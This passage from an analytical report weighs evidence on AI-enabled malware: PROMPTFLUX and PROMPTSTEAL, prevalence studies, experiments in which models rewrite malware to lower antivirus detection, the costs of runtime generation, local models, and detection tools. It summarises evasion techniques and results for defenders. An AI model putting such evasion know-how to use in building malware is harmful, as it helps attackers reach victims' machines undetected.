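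The two sides disagree on one factual question, whether the malware worked. Ars Technica's description overstates the failure. It fits PROMPTFLUX, but Google had observed APT28 using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and even a crude program can steal documents. Google does not say how many victims there were or what they lost, so the scale of the success is unknown.

Google's and Ars Technica's accounts are compatible on detection. Google described what the developers were trying to achieve and gave no detection rates, while Ars Technica described how security products handled the samples. Ars Technica's claim that the samples were easy to detect is plausible, given how little of this malware changes from copy to copy. But security products often begin detecting a sample after researchers have shared it, so easy detection in November does not show that they caught PROMPTSTEAL when APT28 first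 used it.

Google and Beaumont otherwise differed in emphasis. Google called the technique "nascent" and was considering where it might lead, while Beaumont was judging what it could do at the time. Google Threat Intelligence Group soon gave a similar assessment of current capabilities, writing in February 2026 that experimental AI-enabled techniques had not produced "revolutionary paradigm shifts in the threat landscape".

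Google's tone became more urgent later in the year, but largely because of other uses of AI. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. It also described a hacking group with suspected links to China that used AI agents to search for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company. The November edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Attackers can run these agents on their own computers and send only the resulting commands or programs to the victim, so the victim's machine never has to contact a model.

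## What measurements say about the advantage over existing methods

The studies described here measure how much AI-linked malware reaches real computers and how well security products detect malware that a model has rewritten. Two of them also compare the model with an older tool. None compares hand-written, packed and runtime-generated versions of the same malware, and HYAS did not make that comparison for BlackMamba either.

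### AI-linked malware on customers' computers

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware files that use AI, or at least its name. Only 12 (3%) appeared on customers' computers running Palo Alto Networks' endpoint software, and all 12 raised alerts. Unit 42 concludes that the rest were mostly proofs of concept, files that security teams had submitted as tests, and ordinary malware with AI branding.

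The 12 files are weak evidence about runtime generation because Unit 42 does not describe any of their five families as calling a model while running. Eight are listed as FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe its developer partly wrote with a language model. Another is a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. Its installer carried a valid digital signature, an old technique unrelated to AI, which at first kept file-based checks from flagging it. The last three are a backdoor, a password stealer and a malicious Windows component, which Unit 42 links to AI by how attackers built or delivered them.

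The data are also old. The endpoint records run from December 2024 to June 2025, so they end in the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX and before anyone reported HONESTCUE or CLOSEDQUORUM.

Unit 42 searched its records for the hashes of the 405 files. This method can find a program like BlackMamba, whose outer file stays the same, but it misses malware whose file differs on each machine. The 3% may therefore understate how widespread this malware was.

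Twelve alerts out of 12 is limited evidence of a high detection rate. A product that caught only 78% of such files would still catch 12 in a row about 5% of the time, and the eight FunkSec files share a codebase, so they are closer to one test than to eight. Unit 42 also examined only its own company's products, and could only collect malware that somebody had already found. Its conclusion that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes" is reasonable for FunkSec, but it can't be right for malware that requests its code as it runs.

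The study is better evidence of prevalence, and other assessments are consistent with it. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, rates AI malware on a five-level scale, from experiments at level 1 to campaigns without human oversight at level 5. It places most known cases at levels 1 to 3, with PROMPTFLUX at 1 and PROMPTSTEAL at 3, and has no confirmed case at level 5. The scale rates how far attackers have built AI into their operations, so malware at a high level is not necessarily hard to detect. In Unit 42's 2026 interview *AI, Automation and Attacks*, its threat-intelligence director, Andy Piazza, calls attacks with AI-written or model-calling malware "nascent" and says they have not had major impacts. He expects this to change as more attackers adopt AI.

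### Tests of malware rewritten by models

The first experiments used models that are now obsolete. According to *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025), Botacin's *GPThreats-3* (2023) found that GPT-3 struggled to write working malware from a broad description but did better on small, specific tasks. It could also alter existing malware to make new variants. These findings don't show whether its variants evade detection better than those a packer produces.

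In December 2024, Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* reported a test on a few hundred malicious scripts for web pages. A model rewrote each script in several steps, and an automatic check discarded any version whose behaviour had changed. Unit 42's own classifier labelled the final versions benign 88% of the time. In one example, 13 products on VirusTotal had flagged the original script, and none flagged the rewritten one, even four days later.

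The 88% is partly due to the search procedure, which tried several rewrites at each step and kept the one the classifier rated least suspicious. A similar search with an ordinary obfuscator might also have done well. Unit 42 did run such a tool on a set of scripts, but compared its output with the model's only on how random the text was. The model's scripts looked more like normal code. This could be a real advantage, since defenders can recognise the output of popular obfuscators, but without a detection rate for the obfuscated scripts there is no way to tell how large it is. The experiment also helped defenders, because retraining Unit 42's classifier on 10,000 rewritten scripts improved its detection of newer real-world scripts by 10%.

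*LLMalMorph* (2025) comes closest to measuring uplift. It used a self-hosted model to rewrite parts of the source code of ten malware programs, producing 618 variants. For five of the programs, every variant had a lower detection rate on VirusTotal than the original, and the average drop ranged from about 10 to 31 percentage points. For another program, the average detection rate hardly changed.

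Many of the variants no longer behaved like the original. Among those with lower detection rates, the share that closely preserved the original's sequence of system calls ranged from 20% to 86%, depending on the program. Broken malware can be harder to detect because it no longer does anything harmful, and the average detection rates include such variants. The researchers also spent 13.67 hours fixing the model's code by hand, which is only about 80 seconds per variant, but malware running on a victim's machine would have no one to make these fixes.

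The researchers compared the model with Malguise, an earlier research tool that alters finished program files. On the four programs tried with both methods, the average detection rate on VirusTotal was 69.8% for Malguise and 67.3% for the model, an improvement of about 2.5 percentage points that the researchers call marginal. The comparison is rough, because Malguise made only one variant of each program and targeted a different detector. Criminals don't normally use either method, and a good commercial crypter might have had a lower detection rate than both.

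The average detection rate across all the products on VirusTotal can also mislead. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports tests of older automatic tools for altering malware, run when VirusTotal combined results from 70 antivirus engines. Most of the ten leading products resisted well, while some others missed many altered files. A large fall in the average may therefore come mainly from weak products, but an attacker needs to get past the one the victim has installed.

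In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's code varies when it writes the same program repeatedly. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, write a data-stealing program 200 times, in four parts. For half of the programs, they told the model to avoid its earlier solutions. In that half, any two versions of the encryption part differed in at least a quarter of their structure, and software that groups malware by structure had little success grouping the versions of most parts.

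Yet one to three signatures were enough to match all 100 versions of any part. The model left the connections between parts unchanged because the parts had to work together. Signatures could match these connections, much as they could match the subroutines of Win32/Ghost.

This is good evidence that code can vary greatly and still be easy to recognise, but weaker evidence that defenders would detect it in practice. The researchers tested the signatures on the same 100 versions they had derived them from, whereas a defender may have only one or two copies. They had also fixed the connections themselves, so malware with a different design might not share this weakness. They did not test behavioural detection or compare the model with a packer.

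A working program cost $0.41 on average, or $0.73 when the model had to avoid its earlier solutions. At the higher price, 10,000 different copies would cost $7,300. A criminal group could afford that, but once an attacker has a packer, each additional copy costs almost nothing.

### The costs of runtime generation

Generated code often fails, and when malware runs it immediately, there is little chance to catch errors first. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) tested the reliability of generated code with scripts that check whether they are running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts often use. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer.

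| Environment | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware virtual machine | 12/20 | 10/20 | not reported |
| Amazon cloud desktop | 2/20 | 3/20 | 18/20 |
| Physical computer | 18/20 | 18/20 | not reported |

The high scores on the physical computer mean little, because a script that always answered "no" would have scored 20 out of 20 there. The cloud desktop was the harder test, and the older models nearly always failed it. GPT-5's score comes from preliminary tests, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. Netskope measured reliability, not evasion, and did not compare the results with a hand-written script, which a human author could test once and use in every copy.

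Small failure rates add up when malware needs several generated parts. If it needs five, and each works 90% of the time independently of the others, all five work together 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Retrying each failed part once raises each part's chance of working to 99%, and the chance that all five work to 95% (0.99⁵).

Retrying only helps if the malware detects its failures. If it detects half of them, the figure is 75%. A crash is easy to detect, but a script that wrongly reports it is running on a physical computer appears to have worked. Retries also help less when the model lacks the knowledge to do the task. GPT-4 succeeded 3 times in 20, so one retry would raise its chance of success from 15% to 28% if the attempts were independent. The gain is probably smaller, because the model is likely to repeat its mistake.

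Stronger models need fewer retries. If each part works 99% of the time, all five work on the first try 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was already fairly reliable in the study by Hortea and colleagues, where 79 of 100 four-part programs needed no extra model calls. That fell to 63 when the model had to avoid its earlier solutions, so variety made the code somewhat less reliable.

However, the researchers tested each part on their own machine before using it. An attacker can do the same, release only the versions that work, and never contact a model from the victim's computer. This is better than generating code at runtime if the aim is just to make each copy look different. Runtime generation makes more sense when the malware must adapt to something its author could not foresee.

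Another disadvantage is dependence on a provider, which can cancel the malware's access. A stronger commercial model doesn't remove this dependence. Attackers can reduce the risk by spreading requests over several providers, as in CLOSEDQUORUM, or by using stolen access keys. Richard Emerson of Unit 42 describes attackers who use exposed credentials to run up AI bills in someone else's name. The provider then has to recognise misuse within a legitimate customer's account, which is harder than closing an account that the attacker opened.

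Malware that calls a model has to contain or obtain a prompt, the provider's address and usually a key, and defenders can search for all of these. In *Introducing CAIRN*, Fetterman (2026) describes Talos's toolkit for doing this. CAIRN works from information that other services have already extracted, such as readable text in the file and the addresses the malware contacted in a sandbox, so it doesn't need to download or run the malware itself. It has up to 24 filters for finding candidates.

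It then sorts the files into three levels. The first means only that AI-related text is present, as it is in much legitimate software. The second requires a combination that suggests the program uses AI for an attack, and the third is for known malware families. A packer can hide the text in a file, but the sandbox may still record a connection to the provider.

A connection to an AI provider is not always suspicious. In Unit 42's experiment with web pages that assemble malicious code at runtime, the code bypassed network analysis because it came from a trusted AI provider's address. Unit 42 recommends watching what the code does in the browser, which is a form of behavioural detection.

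### Running the model locally

If the model runs on the victim's machine, the malware needs no key or connection to a provider. The model may still leave traces, and Fetterman lists a CAIRN filter for software that runs models locally. The model used for *LLMalMorph* takes up 12 gigabytes, which is a lot to download unnoticed, and many office computers would run it slowly if at all. If the attacker runs the model on a separate server, the malware has to contact that server, much as Storm did.

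Recorded Future had seen no malware in real use that brought its own model. The worm built by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues has since shown that this is possible, although the worm needs infected machines with suitable graphics processors.

The minimum size of a useful model depends on the task and on training. Hortea and colleagues tried seven local models on the file-searching part of their program. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and only 5.1% of its attempts worked. All seven models were tiny, so the researchers go too far in concluding that leading commercial models remain essential.

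In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) got much better results from open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters by training them further on real malicious scripts for PowerShell, a Windows command language. Consumer hardware is enough for this training. They ran each generated script in a sandbox and compared the suspicious events it caused with those caused by the real malware it was meant to imitate. The two sets of events were identical in 48.4% of cases.

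An attacker could therefore run a capable model without a provider's permission. But the models worked from detailed descriptions, which a beginner might not be able to write, and the study did not measure evasion. If a generated script causes the same events as the original, behavioural detection can look for those events even when the code is completely different. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) calls attacks that write code at runtime with local models "extremely difficult to detect" because their variability is almost unlimited, but variability of code is not enough to support that conclusion.

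### The advantage in writing malware

The evidence for uplift is stronger for AI-assisted malware, where the benefit is speed or skill rather than disguise. Unit 42 counts seven FunkSec builds in six days in January 2025, although its list of files contains eight, and thinks this pace suggests that a language model helped. The pace alone is weak evidence, because a programmer can make several builds in a day without AI, and Storm's servers were releasing modified files several times an hour in 2007. The time taken to write each new feature would be a better measure, but Unit 42 does not report it.

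Arctic Wolf, another security company, found 22,331 files in malware collections between February 2025 and February 2026 that matched its rules for AI-related code. About 8% appeared to call an AI model while running, and about 7% contained an access key for one. Arctic Wolf describes most of that use as primitive, such as generating names or messages. It could link only 1.4% of the files to known attackers.

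Signature-based antivirus products had missed 39% of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. The company takes this as a sign of evasion or new code, but signatures often miss new files whoever wrote them, and Arctic Wolf gives no figure for human-written malware of the same age. Some of the files could not have worked, because the scripts tried to load a well-known password-stealing program as if it were a Python library and crashed before doing any harm.

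Many people are trying to write malware with AI. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts, found that 560 had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. These figures don't show how many of these people could have done this without AI.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a closer look at individual attackers, based on logs that AI coding tools had left on their machines. One person with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use it with. The tool partly worked, but its owner could not fix it without the model. Another person, who knew a lot about bulk email but less about software, had a model build an entire mailing system. Throughout the logged period, the system's messages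 failed a standard authentication check, and much of the model's work was repairing problems it had caused.

Skilled attackers gained far more from AI. Talos describes a framework called Hephaestus that can carry out an attack without human intervention, from finding a target to securing lasting access. Its operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Emerson of Unit 42 mentions a case in which an AI agent handled an extortion attack from start to finish, though not fully autonomously.

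Talos could study only people who had left logs behind, and it had no comparison group without AI. Still, experts seem to have gained much more from AI than beginners did. For disguising malware, one would expect the opposite, since experts already have good packers. But there was no comparable tool for running a whole attack unattended, so a model had much more to add there, and it took an expert to make use of it.
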